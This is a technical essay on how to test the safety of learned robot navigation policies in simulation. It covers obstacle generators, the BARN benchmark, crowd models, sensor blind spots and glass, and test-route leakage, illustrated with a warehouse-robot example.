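The robot in Jestel and colleagues' simulator measures 32 by 24 centimetres, or 40 centimetres from corner to corner. The generators were set to leave gaps of at least 50 centimetres. The robot could therefore turn on the spot in any gap, with 5 centimetres to spare on each side, and the results don't cover gaps of 35 centimetres. A larger robot might not fit through a 50-centimetre gap. Operating conditions should therefore state gap widths relative to the robot's size, along with obstacle density. Density doesn't determine gap width, because a few obstacles can leave one very tight gap and many small obstacles can leave only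 wide gaps.

More maps from the same generator help up to a point. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, trained policies on different numbers of cluttered maps and tested them on 50 held-out ones. The first version of their paper gives these results:

| Training maps | Success on held-out maps |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 54% |
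| 50 | 65% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 250 | 74% |

When trained on five maps, the policy did about 56 percentage points worse on held-out maps than on its training maps, a sign that it had largely memorised them. The gap shrank to 15 points with 100 training maps and hardly changed with more. All the maps came from one generator, so the remaining gap appeared even though the kind of layout was the same.

Many developers also control the order in which layouts appear. This schedule, called a curriculum, usually runs from easy to hard. In *X-Nav* (2025), each simulated robot starts at the lowest level, with few, small obstacles. It moves up to denser clutter and larger obstacles if it finishes an episode close enough to the goal, and back down if it finishes too far away.

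Corsi, Camponogara and Farinelli (2024), in *Aquatic Navigation*, trained a simulated underwater vehicle to steer through caves, using a curriculum that began with a wide cave without currents. Compared with training on the whole task at once, the curriculum barely improved performance, but the vehicle hit the rocks much less often. The researchers also limited the size of policy updates more tightly between phases of the curriculum, which may have contributed.

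The last stage of the curriculum matters most for a safety claim. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to do well on the training schedule but forget simpler behaviour or fail under the conditions it was meant for. It recommends keeping some easy cases throughout training and checking that the final mixture covers the intended use. If a curriculum promotes robots by success rate, they may also never reach its hardest level, and the range of obstacles in the configuration file would then be wider than the range the policy has practised on.

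To find out whether the order of the layouts helps, a developer needs to compare the curriculum-trained policy with one that trains on the full range of layouts in random order. Without this comparison, the developer could attribute an improvement to the curriculum when it comes simply from training on difficult layouts. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) includes this comparison and another with a policy that trains only on the easiest layouts.

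### BARN: a shared set of obstacle courses

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare when each uses its own generator. *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (Perille, Truong and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced the Benchmark for Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN), a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses. Xu, Liu and colleagues took their maps from this set.

BARN generates its courses with a cellular automaton, which updates each cell of a grid based on its neighbours. The program randomly fills between 15% and 30% of a 30-by-30 grid. It then passes over the grid two to four times, filling any cell with at least five filled neighbours out of eight and emptying any cell with one or none. This gathers the scattered cells into clumps that look more like real obstacles. The program picks a start on the left edge and a goal on the right, and discards the map if no route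 connects them, so BARN also leaves out the case where the robot should stop because it has no route to the goal.

Perille and colleagues describe each course by five measures: the distance to the nearest obstacle, how far the robot can see, how often free and blocked directions alternate around it, how tight the space is along its narrowest axis, and how much the route bends. All but the last are averages along the path, so a long easy route with one very tight gap can get the same value as a moderately tight route. They ranked the courses by the average travel time per metre of two conventional planners, each run five times on every map, adding 30 seconds for a failed run. This ranking measures difficulty for those two planners, and a learned policy may struggle on different maps.

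An annual competition, the BARN Challenge, scores each run as

$$s = \mathbf{1}_{\text{success}} \times \frac{OT}{\text{clip}(AT,\, 2\,OT,\, 8\,OT)},$$

where $AT$ is the robot's travel time and $OT$ is the time that the shortest path would take at a constant 2 metres per second. The clip function raises $AT$ to $2\,OT$ if it is smaller and lowers it to $8\,OT$ if it is larger. A successful run therefore scores between 0.125 and 0.5, while collisions and timeouts both score zero.

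Treating all failures alike can hide a safety difference. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) compares two learned policies on the 300 public maps. Their scores (0.4313 and 0.4200) and success rates (86.3% and 84.0%) are close, but the first policy collides in 3.0% of runs (9 collisions) and the second in 6.7% (20 collisions).

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which 17 teams entered a simulated round with ten runs on each of 50 unpublished maps. The best team, IN2BOT, averaged 0.4975 out of a possible 0.5 per run, so at least 498 of its 500 runs must have succeeded.

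Four teams then competed with real robots on three courses built from cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres of clearance. Before its timed runs, each team had to attempt each course without adjusting its software, and only one of these 12 attempts succeeded. IN2BOT won with an official result of seven successes out of nine, which counts only the best three of five timed runs per course. Across all listed runs, including the untimed attempts, IN2BOT and the runner-up, EW-Glab, each succeeded in 7 of 18. EW-Glab had lost its wireless connection for most of its session on the third course.

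The real courses also differed from the simulated ones in length and tightness, so the drop from over 99% to 39% reflects more than the sim-to-real gap. It does show that a near-perfect score on one set of obstacles is weak evidence that the robot can handle a harder set.

For the second year running, every team in the real-robot final used conventional software without machine learning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to how easily engineers can understand, debug and adjust such software. Adjustment also matters when comparing methods. In the first version of their paper, Xu, Liu and colleagues reported that a conventional planner succeeded 43% of the time on the static test maps, compared with 65% for their basic learned policy. In the 2022 version, the planner reached 82% and the learned policy stayed at 65%.

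### Obstacles that move on a script

The obstacles in BARN are static. Its companion set, DynaBARN, has moving obstacles, but few teams have worked on it, and the organisers now plan to concentrate on static courses. The highest DynaBARN score on the results page of the BARN Challenge (2026) is 0.1236. If the same formula applies, a robot could get that score with a success rate anywhere from 25% to 99%, depending on how fast it drove.

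The simplest moving obstacles follow a script and do not react to the robot. Xu, Liu and colleagues built two kinds of scene this way. In one, 10 to 15 small boxes cross the floor in straight lines at 1 to 1.5 metres per second. In the other, two long walls move back and forth in opposite directions, and the robot can pass only while they are moving apart.

Memory helped the robot much more with the walls than with the boxes. With the boxes, a policy that saw only the current scan succeeded in 50% of test episodes by dodging whatever came close, and the best policy with a short history succeeded in 52%. With the walls, history raised success from 67% to 82%, because the robot had to work out which way the walls were moving before choosing a path. A developer who tested only with boxes might conclude that the warehouse robot needs no memory, and then send it to a doorway where a roller shutter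 is closing.

Scripted obstacles are useful for comparing policies because their movements are easy to repeat. But they are poor models of pedestrians, who change direction, stop to talk and usually try to avoid the robot.

### Simulated people who react

Reactive crowd models calculate each person's movement from what is around them. The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats a pedestrian as a particle that is drawn towards a destination and pushed away by other people. A common form gives person $i$ the acceleration

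$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0\,\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{v}_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} A\, e^{(r_{ij} - d_{ij})/B}\,\mathbf{n}_{ij}.$$

The first term brings the velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$ back to the preferred speed $v_i^0$ in the desired direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ within about $\tau$. The sum adds a push away from every other person $j$, in direction $\mathbf{n}_{ij}$. The push grows quickly as the distance $d_{ij}$ between the two people's centres approaches $r_{ij}$, the distance at which they touch. $A$ sets the strength of the push and $B$ sets its range. Walls add similar terms.

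Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) works with velocities instead of forces. For two walkers on a collision course, it finds the smallest change $\mathbf{u}$ in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. Each walker then takes on half of that change. Walker A, now moving at $\mathbf{v}_A$, may choose any new velocity $\mathbf{v}$ that satisfies

$$\left(\mathbf{v} - \left(\mathbf{v}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}\right)\right)\cdot \mathbf{n} \ge 0,$$

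where $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction of $\mathbf{u}$. Among the velocities that satisfy this condition for everyone nearby, the walker takes the one closest to the velocity they would prefer.

ORCA works well when everybody follows it, but a robot trained among simulated people who all follow it can learn to rely on them moving aside. Suppose the warehouse robot, 0.7 metres wide, meets a person 0.5 metres wide head-on. Their centres have to pass at least 0.6 metres apart, and 0.8 metres would leave a small margin. If the simulated person always moves 0.4 metres aside, the robot needs to move only 0.4 metres itself, and a wider swerve would take longer. If the robot makes the same swerve for a real person who is reading a delivery note and walks straight on, they collide.

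The policy may learn to do even less than its half of the avoidance. An ORCA walker recalculates at every time step, so if the robot holds its course, the walker makes half of the velocity change still needed to avoid a collision, then half of what is left after that. A robot that drives straight ahead will often get through, and it arrives sooner than one that gives way.

Even a correctly set collision penalty cannot correct this, because the collisions it should penalise rarely occur in training. In the earlier example with a penalty of 100, the risky route had the higher expected reward whenever its collision probability was below 1.8%. If simulated people step aside so reliably that driving straight at them causes a collision in only 0.5% of episodes, training will favour this behaviour. With real people who do not look up, the collision rate might be 20%.

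### Making the robot invisible

A common remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated people, who still avoid each other. In the social force model, this means leaving the robot out of the sum of forces on each person. The robot then has to do all the avoiding and gains nothing by expecting people to yield.

Simulated people who can't see the robot will walk into it from behind or from the side, even when it is standing still. Stopping is often the safest response in a real warehouse, but it doesn't reliably protect the robot in training, so the policy may learn to dart away instead. In a dense crowd there may be no path that avoids everyone, so the robot either collides whatever it does or learns to keep well away from people and arrives late. It also can't learn ordinary cooperation, such as edging forward at a doorway until somebody lets it through.

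Oblivious people also make test results harder to interpret. The collision rate includes contacts that an attentive person would have prevented, and it counts a robot driving into someone's leg the same as a person bumping into a parked robot. Recording the robot's speed at each contact would distinguish these two cases.

The invisible setting is not a worst case, because its simulated people don't know the robot is there and so never react to it unpredictably. A real person may notice the robot late and jump the wrong way, stop dead in front of it, or step into its path to see whether it brakes. A robot that passes in the invisible setting may therefore still be unsafe among real people.

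Developers can avoid both extremes by varying how attentive the simulated people are, so that some yield to the robot, some yield late and some never yield. Because the robot cannot tell in advance which people will yield, it has to wait for evidence that someone is giving way before relying on it. The proportion of each type is still a guess unless someone has observed how people behave at the site.

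### Replaying real pedestrians

Recordings of real pedestrians solve part of this problem because they capture hesitations, detours and groups that a formula may miss. But replayed pedestrians, like those in the invisible setting, do not react to the robot, and they walk through it if it blocks their way.

When the robot replaces a recorded pedestrian, the other pedestrians still move as they did to make room for that person. This leaves a gap for a robot that follows roughly the same path, but doesn't help one that takes another path. Policies that move like the missing person therefore look better than they are. The recording also contains no reactions to a robot unless one was present when the recording was made.

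### Changing the people between training and testing

Changing the simulated people without retraining the policy shows how much the policy depends on them. Foo and colleagues made an extreme change of this kind by training policies with no moving obstacles and then testing them with 13 simulated pedestrians walking along random paths between the robot's start and its goal. The success rate of the policy with a lidar fell from 95.5% on static layouts like those in its training to 79.5% with the pedestrians. The success rate of a second policy, which used a forward-facing depth camera, fell from 95.4% to 77.6%.

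Training with static obstacles taught the robots something useful about avoiding moving people, but they failed between four and five times as often around people as in static scenes. It is uncertain how much of this increase the pedestrians caused, because the scenes with people weren't copies of the static ones with pedestrians added. Foo and colleagues report only success rates for these scenes, so the failures could be collisions or timeouts. Robots with lidar succeeded in 19 more episodes out of 1,024 than robots with a camera, which could easily be chance, even though a forward-facing camera cannot see people approaching from the side. Foo and colleagues name sudden interactions and dense crowds as likely failure cases, since the policy reacts to people without predicting where they will go.

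A more informative test of the warehouse robot would keep the layouts, starts and goals fixed and change only how the people move. The testers would run the same policy among people who yield, people who ignore the robot, and people whose movements are replayed from site recordings. If the collision rate were 0.1% among people who yield and 4% among people who ignore the robot, the policy would be relying on people to get out of its way.

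Descriptions of test encounters often don't specify whether the person steps aside. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) proposes a standard card for each type of encounter, such as a head-on approach, a blind corner or a narrow doorway. The card for the head-on approach specifies that the person walks in the opposite direction to the robot, with enough room to pass. It deliberately leaves open what the person does next, so that the scenario covers the variety of real behaviour. That suits studies of natural encounters, but a safety test needs separate results for people who step aside and people who don't.

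The example simulation-rate claim given at the start has the same gap. The claim was fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 episodes among simulated people walking at up to 1.6 metres per second, which covers their speed but not whether they get out of the robot's way.

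## What does the sensor layout let the robot see, and miss?

The policy detects simulated walls, pallets and people only through sensor readings. If an obstacle doesn't affect those readings, no collision penalty can teach the robot to avoid it. If the simulated sensors detect an obstacle that the real ones would miss, the policy learns to rely on readings it won't get in the warehouse.

### How simulators model sensors

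Most simulators model a laser scanner by ray casting. For each beam, the program draws a straight line from the scanner and calculates the distance to the first surface on that line. The basic models of other sensors are just as simple and leave out much of what goes wrong in practice.

| Sensor | What a basic model computes | What it commonly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planar laser scanner | Distance to the first surface along each beam, with all beams in one horizontal plane | Glass, black or shiny surfaces, a slight tilt, the time a scan takes |
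| 3D lidar | The same, for several rings of beams at different upward and downward angles | The same, plus small offsets between rings and parts of the robot that block the view |
| Depth camera | Distance to the first surface for each pixel | Missing values in sunlight, on shiny or plain surfaces and beyond a few metres |
| Colour camera | An image drawn from surface textures and virtual lights | Glare, poor exposure, motion blur, dirt on the lens |

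Developers can add some of these errors. Foo and colleagues added a random error of about a centimetre to each distance from their simulated 32-ring lidar, and made it larger at longer range and at the edges of objects. They also gave each ring its own small offset, deleted some readings at random, blanked out whole blocks to imitate a payload in the way, and added false returns from thin poles near the sensor. But none of these errors makes a beam pass through a window and return the distance to the wall behind it.

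A basic simulator also gives the policy each scan without delay, but a real scan might be 0.2 seconds old when the policy uses it. In that time, a robot driving towards a rack at 1.5 metres per second gets 30 centimetres closer to it than the scan shows. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 62 centimetres.

### Over, under and between the beams

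Suppose the warehouse robot's planar scanner is 0.2 metres above the floor. Its beams pass under a table top at 0.7 metres and can hit only the legs. The robot might fit under the table when empty, but if it were carrying a metre-high stack of boxes, it would drive the stack into the table's edge. The beams also pass over an empty Euro pallet, which is 0.144 metres high.

A simulator that treats obstacles as shapes on a floor plan can't reproduce either collision, because every obstacle in it crosses the scanner's plane. Three-dimensional simulators can have the same limitation. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an obstacle-avoidance policy for a wheeled robot with a 32-ring lidar. All the cylinders and walls in their simulator were 2 metres tall, so training never included a table or a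 pallet.

A 3D lidar has a blind zone near the floor, whose size depends on the sensor's height $h$ and on the angle $\theta$ of its lowest beam below the horizontal. An object of height $k$ disappears from view once it is closer than

$$d = \frac{h - k}{\tan\theta}.$$

Jeong and colleagues mount their lidar 0.63 metres above the floor. Its lowest beam points 55 degrees down, so an empty pallet stays visible until it is 0.34 metres from the sensor. If the lowest beam pointed only 15 degrees down, the pallet would disappear from view at 1.8 metres, and the robot would need memory to keep track of it.

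Their policy has a memory of this kind. The program marks lidar hits between 0.1 and 1.0 metres above the floor on a small grid map around the robot, and multiplies old marks by 0.9 at each step so that people who have walked past fade from the map. Jeong and colleagues say that this map makes the policy compatible with other lidars or depth cameras without retraining. But with the 15-degree lidar, at the robot's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, its front would reach the pallet about 2.5 seconds after the pallet left the view. At 15 steps per second, the mark would by then have faded to about 2% of its original strength, leaving the robot unable to detect the pallet even though the new sensor fits the policy's input format.

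Thin obstacles can also fall between neighbouring beams. At range $r$, beams separated by an angle $\Delta\theta$ (in radians) are about $r\,\Delta\theta$ apart. Beams 10 degrees apart are 0.52 metres apart at a range of 3 metres, so a chair leg 3 centimetres thick fits easily between them. Jestel and colleagues use 1,200 beams over 270 degrees, which are 1.2 centimetres apart at 3 metres and about 4 centimetres apart at 10 metres.

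Driving forward helps the robot detect a chair leg that sits between two beams, because the leg then crosses one beam after another, but it may help only briefly. For example, a robot with a beam every 10 degrees and a scan every 0.1 seconds drives straight ahead at 1.5 metres per second. A chair leg starts 3 metres away, halfway between the forward beam and the next one. The leg is 26 centimetres to one side of the scanner's path, so a robot 0.7 metres wide would hit it. The second beam crosses the leg when it is about 1.5 metres ahead, and the leg stays in that beam for 17 centimetres of travel. The policy therefore gets only one or two scans that show the leg, when the robot has little more than the 1.1 metres it needs to stop. A third beam crosses the leg at about 0.7 metres, which is too late to stop.

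### Reducing 1,200 beams to 30 numbers

Even if the scanner has closely spaced beams, the policy may not receive them all, because many developers shrink the scan to make training faster. To reduce 1,200 distances to 30, the program can keep every 40th beam, or divide the scan into 30 sectors and keep the shortest distance in each.

Keeping every 40th beam recreates the chair-leg problem, since the remaining beams are 9 degrees apart. At 3 metres, the leg shows up in two or three of the original beams, and there is about a 6% chance that one of them is kept. Keeping the shortest distance from each group of beams preserves the leg every time. Foo and colleagues used this method to reduce each lidar ring from 900 readings to 180.

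The minimum also makes the leg appear to fill a whole sector, which is 47 centimetres wide at 3 metres, so narrow passages can disappear from the scan. A passage is guaranteed to contain a fully open sector only if it spans two sector widths. A passage 0.8 metres wide may therefore look closed until the robot is about 2.5 metres away, and if the policy turns the robot back before then, the robot will miss it.

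Keeping the minimum makes false readings a bigger problem. If dust or stray reflections cause a false near reading in one beam out of 1,000, keeping every 40th beam gives a false obstacle in about 3% of scans, while keeping the minimum gives more than one per scan on average. The minimum is still usually the better choice for collision avoidance, because a missed obstacle may cause a collision and a false one only delays the robot. Developers should measure both types of error, and the real robot has to reduce its beams the same way the simulator does.

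### Glass, black surfaces and bright light

Compact lidars commonly use infrared light with a wavelength of 905 nanometres. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard* that glass may let this light through, reflect it away like a mirror or send back only a weak return. If the beam passes through, the lidar measures the distance to whatever is behind the pane, and the robot's map shows open floor where there is a glass door. A basic ray-casting simulator makes the opposite error by stopping the beam at the pane as if the glass were opaque.

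Lidar can detect glass by its reflection, but according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), this works reliably only at close range and nearly head-on. A robot driving along a glass wall meets neither condition. In a flight experiment in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a standard navigation system left a hole in its map where a glass door stood and planned a path through the door, though the researchers did not let the drone fly it.

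In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (GRASP Lab, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) describes both crashes. Serve Robotics said three sensors on the first robot had failed at once. Coco Robotics blamed the second crash on dull light and a remote operator who had steered the robot through the shelter.

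Serve's chief executive called the triple failure unusual, because one sensor normally catches what another misses. If three sensors each miss 1% of obstacles independently, all three miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. But every sensor that depends on light can miss clean glass, so their failures are not independent, and the rate at which all three miss glass could be close to the rate for a single sensor. Ultrasound would add more protection than another camera, because sound does not pass through the pane. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* records that Serve afterwards changed how its robots drive near bus shelters and updated their perception software and their hardware.

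Guo and colleagues map glass from a wheeled robot by combining a camera with lidar. A network finds panes in the camera image, and the program uses lidar points from the surrounding frames to locate each pane. Over 2.1 kilometres of driving in nine large scenes, the version with a panoramic camera mapped 85% of the glass. The version with an ordinary camera mapped 82%, compared with at most 61% for earlier methods given the same images. The researchers also measured how much free space each method wrongly marked as blocked, because a misplaced pane can close a passage on the map. The coverage is a large improvement, but a safety claim about a building with glass doors would still have to account for the 15% of the glass that the better version missed.

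Lighting can also interfere with a robot's reading of traffic signals. In Tallinn, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove into a road against a red pedestrian light, and at least nine passengers were hurt when a bus braked to avoid it. The Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *闯红灯撞公交还肇事逃逸*, reports that the company's head of operations blamed a bright billboard and traffic lights for disturbing the robot's sensors, but objects that both are common at city junctions. If the explanation is right, tests in uniform daylight would have missed the fault.

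### When a missing reading looks like free space

Black surfaces absorb much of a laser's light, so a scanner may get no return from them. A network still needs a number for each beam, so Foo and colleagues fill in the lidar's maximum working range. This is correct in an open yard where there is nothing to hit, but a black cabinet that returns nothing will look like 20 metres of clear floor. Jeong and colleagues' map has a similar ambiguity, because it uses zero both for empty cells and for areas the lidar has not yet covered.

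Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, give the policy a separate input that marks what the sensors cover. Their robot is a quadrotor drone, so the numbers don't apply to a warehouse vehicle, but the method could. The program converts each depth-camera pixel into a point in space, using the camera's known position, orientation and lens. It then combines the points from all cameras into one image that covers every direction around the robot, divided into cells of 4 by 4 degrees, and keeps the nearest distance in each cell. A second image of the same size, the validity mask, marks each cell 1 if a camera covers it and 0 if none does.

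One policy can serve many camera layouts because every layout produces the same two images. Rehberg and Alexis trained the policy with one to four cameras in random positions and orientations, then tested it with up to seven. Each evaluation used 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Cameras | Share of cells covered | Success rate | Crash rate | Crash rate if one camera fails mid-flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
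| 1 | 12% | 78% | 13% | not tested |
| 2 | 22% | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 31% | 91% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 94% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 46% | 95% | 3% | not tested |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 4% | not tested |
| 7 | 55% | 94% | 3% | not tested |

Adding cameras, up to four, made the drone crash less often. The differences between layouts with four or more cameras are small enough to be chance. Even with one camera, the drone crashed in only 13% of episodes, partly because the reward favoured flying in directions that a camera covered. In a real corridor, a drone whose only working camera faced away from the goal turned on the spot before setting off.

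Losing a camera mid-flight raised the crash rate to about what it would have been without that camera from the start. But in this test the program set the failed camera's part of the mask to zero, so the policy had a signal that the camera was gone. If a camera froze and kept sending its last image, the mask would still mark it as working. The mask also doesn't show where there is glass, because a camera that measures the wall behind a pane still covers that direction.

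The benefit of the mask is harder to isolate than the overall result suggests, because the full system also included an extra training task in which the network had to reproduce both images from its own compressed version. Averaged over one to four cameras, the full system crashed in 8% of episodes and succeeded in 88%. Without the mask or the extra task, it crashed in 12% and succeeded in 76%. With the mask alone, it crashed in 10% and succeeded in only 66%, and it timed out in 24%, twice as often as with neither. The information about blind spots apparently made the drone fly more hesitantly until the extra task taught the network to use it. Rehberg and Alexis did not test the extra task without the mask.

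Performance held up when the program was given wrong camera positions and angles. It tolerated errors of about 9 degrees in yaw (left or right), 6.75 degrees in pitch (up or down) and 13.5 degrees in roll, and position errors of 4 centimetres horizontally and 2 centimetres vertically. These tolerances apply to a drone among randomly placed obstacles. At 3 metres, a yaw error of 9 degrees shifts an obstacle's apparent position sideways by 47 centimetres, which a robot with 5 centimetres to spare on each side could not tolerate.

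On the ground, Foo and colleagues also tested their lidar and camera policies with the robot starting about 10 centimetres from a wall. The lidar policy succeeded in 88.9% of episodes and the camera policy in 80.0%. They attribute the difference to collisions during turns, when the robot swings into something outside the camera's narrower view. But the camera policy did better in a simulated scene called AbandonedCable (88.6% against 81.5%), possibly because its dense image showed thin and low obstacles that the lidar's beams missed.

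### Information that no real sensor provides

A simulator has the exact position of every object, including those behind a rack, and a record of which objects are people. Researchers call such information privileged when the real robot will not have it. Whether it undermines a safety claim depends on which part of the program uses it.

Foo and colleagues use the simulator's exact geometry only during training. They gave the network two extra tasks, with correct answers supplied by the simulator: labeling what each lidar point had hit, and mapping free and blocked ground, including ground hidden from the lidar. Together, these tasks raised the average success rate in the training environments from 63.4% to 95.5%. The gain was largest around pits, where success rose from 26.8% to 92.1%. The critic, a second network that estimates how well an episode is likely to go, can also receive exact geometry.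 The robot needs neither the critic nor the labels after training, so its policy runs on lidar, its own motion data and the direction to the goal.

The problem arises when the policy itself receives privileged information. In Safety Gym, the simulated robots have a separate lidar-like reading for each type of object, so they can tell a fragile vase from a hazard zone painted on the floor. A real lidar measures only distances and would not detect the painted zone. Some crowd simulators give the policy a list of everyone's exact position and velocity. On the warehouse robot, a person detector would have to produce that list, and it would miss people behind racks, briefly lose track of others and sometimes mistake a coat stand for a person.

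Developers can more easily overlook that a basic simulator gives the robot the exact distance and direction to its goal. A real robot has to estimate its own position, and the estimate may be off by half a metre after its wheels slip. To measure how this affects the collision rate, a developer can run the same test episodes twice, first with exact values and then with values from the software that will run on the robot. Only the collision rate from the second run can support a claim about the robot.

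### What to state, and when to test again

A claim about the warehouse robot should include enough detail about its sensors for someone else to rebuild the test. A simulation-rate claim might specify one planar scanner, mounted 0.2 metres above the floor and level to within half a degree. It might also specify 1,200 beams over 270 degrees, which the program reduces to 30 sector minimums, and scans no more than 0.1 seconds old. The description should also specify that the test layouts contain no glass, no table tops and nothing lower than 0.2 metres, and what the policy receives when a beam gets no return. It should include any blocked sectors too. A payload box hid part of the view on Foo and colleagues' real robot, and they masked the rear 120 degrees of the scan.

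Small changes in mounting can matter more than they appear to. If a knock tilts the scanner down by 1 degree, its forward beam hits the floor 11.5 metres away. At 2 degrees, the beam hits the floor 5.7 metres away, where the floor looks like a wall. A sideways error of 1 degree shifts the measured position of an obstacle 3 metres away by 5 centimetres, which is as much as the clearance on each side of Jestel and colleagues' robot in its tightest gaps. Rerunning the original test episodes with errors of this size added may be enough, provided the robot's mounting keeps the error within the range tested.

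Raising the scanner from 0.2 to 0.3 metres would make it miss a box 25 centimetres high in the warehouse. In a simulator where every obstacle is 2 metres tall, the collision rate would not change, which could be mistaken for evidence that the new height is safe. The developers need new tests with obstacles of realistic heights, and possibly new training. Foo and colleagues warn that a lidar with a different beam pattern might require training the scan-processing part of their network again from scratch. That would produce a new policy, and the old collision rates would not apply to it.

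Whether a sensor layout is adequate also depends on the robot's body. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *EA-Nav* that the same view can require different movements from different robots. They train their navigation networks from recorded examples instead of by reinforcement learning. As inputs, they include the robot's length, width and height, and the height of the tallest obstacle it can drive over. Stacking boxes on the warehouse robot changes none of its scans but turns the table top into an obstacle, so the safety claim needs new evidence.

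## How should test routes and measures be chosen?

To get new evidence about a robot, developers must decide which routes it will attempt and what to record on each trip. The claims they can support depend on whether they repeat a fixed set of routes, draw routes at random, write difficult cases by hand, or mix routes in the proportions they expect at the site.

### Choosing the routes

Fixed routes suit comparison claims. If the old and new policies attempt the same 1,000 trips, neither gets an easier set by luck, and the developers can look up the trips on which only one policy collided. The routes lose their value if the developers keep adjusting the policy until it does well on them.

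A simulation-rate claim needs test routes drawn at random from the generator named in the claim, since only a random sample represents everything the generator could produce. Developers can draw the sample once and keep it fixed, provided nobody uses it to make decisions about the policy.

Hand-written cases test known dangers, such as a person stepping out from behind a rack. A collision in one of them is good evidence of a fault. But the share of cases that end in a collision is not an estimate of the collision rate in ordinary use, because someone picked the cases for their difficulty. The same applies to hard cases found by a search program.

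A sample of test routes weighted by expected use comes closest to measuring what the warehouse operator wants to know, but it requires records of how often the robot drives each kind of route. The results support only a claim about the collision rate in simulation until someone has shown that the simulator predicts real collisions.

Foo and colleagues combined several of these approaches to test RangeNav, their lidar navigation system. They used 1,024 fixed pairs of start and goal in each environment, including the four held-out scenes, and added separate tests with nearby walls and with pedestrians. Because the pairs are fixed, two policies can be compared episode by episode, which is more informative than comparing the published totals. In the pedestrian test, the totals show only that the lidar policy succeeded in 19 more episodes than the camera policy. Chance would be an unlikely explanation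 if the lidar policy succeeded wherever the camera policy did and in 19 other episodes, but quite plausible if it succeeded in 119 episodes where the camera policy failed and failed in 100 where the camera policy succeeded.

The lidar policy failed 11.1% of episodes in the side-wall test, a hand-written hard case. If the warehouse robot started about 10 centimetres from a wall on 2% of its trips, such starts would contribute about 0.2 percentage points to its overall failure rate. They might contribute less to its collision rate, because an episode can also fail through a timeout, a fall or excessive tilt. Foo and colleagues report no collision rates, so their results can support a claim that one policy reaches its goals more often than another, but not that it collides less.

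### Leakage from the test into the design

Leakage occurs when information about the test affects the training or the developers' choices, which makes the results look better than they would on new routes.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test results can make a policy look safer than it is. Training programs save copies of the network, or checkpoints, at regular intervals, and developers often keep the one that does best in a test. Suppose a training run produces 100 checkpoints, each with a true collision rate of 2% per episode, and the developers test each one once on each of 200 maps. If the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one checkpoint completes all 200 maps without a collision. The developers would then report a collision rate of zero for a policy whose true rate is 2%.

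Researchers need one set of maps for training, another for choosing the checkpoint, and a third that they don't use until they have chosen it. Jestel and colleagues checked their policies every million steps, or 100 times per run, on maps separate from the training maps.

A claim about unfamiliar sites needs tests on whole map generators or whole buildings that the developers kept out of training. New maps from the same procedural generator are not enough, because changing the random seed, the number the generator starts from, gives a new layout built by the same rules. Jestel and colleagues' sparse specialist collided in only 0.5% of episodes on new sparse maps but in 96.7% of episodes in mazes. Describing it as "tested on 1,000 unseen maps" would mislead a customer with narrow aisles.

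*NeuronsGym* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a 5-by-8-metre arena with fixed obstacles and five movable goal blocks, so every test layout shares most of its geometry with the training layouts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixed layouts leave a policy poorly prepared for changes in the real world.

Test scenes can also leak into training before reinforcement learning begins. Foo and colleagues first trained the scan-processing part of their network on about 144,000 simulated scans from the TartanGround scene collection. Their four held-out scenes come from the same collection. The policy did not drive in those scenes during training, but the paper does not state whether any of the earlier scans came from them.

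Training results also vary by chance, because each run starts from different random values. Jestel and colleagues' graph specialist had an average collision rate of 12.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points between runs. The best of three runs typically has a collision rate about 0.85 standard deviations below the average, so reporting only that run would have lowered the figure to about 9% without any improvement in the method.

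The average across the trained networks is the right figure for a claim about a training method, but a warehouse robot runs only one of those networks. The developers may choose the best one, but they then have to measure its collision rate on new maps.

### Weighting the results by expected use

The mix of routes at a site can change which policy is safer. If a share $w_k$ of trips is of kind $k$, and the policy collides on a share $p_k$ of those trips, its overall collision rate is

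$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

For a site where 90% of trips resemble Jestel and colleagues' sparse maps and 10% resemble their mazes, the collision rates of the sparse specialist and the combined policy (trained on all four generators) are

$$\text{specialist: } 0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 96.7\% \approx 10.1\%,$$
$$\text{combined: } 0.9 \times 0.9\% + 0.1 \times 4.2\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

Other mixes give very different results:

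| Share of trips in mazes | Sparse specialist | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 15% | 14.9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 2.6% |

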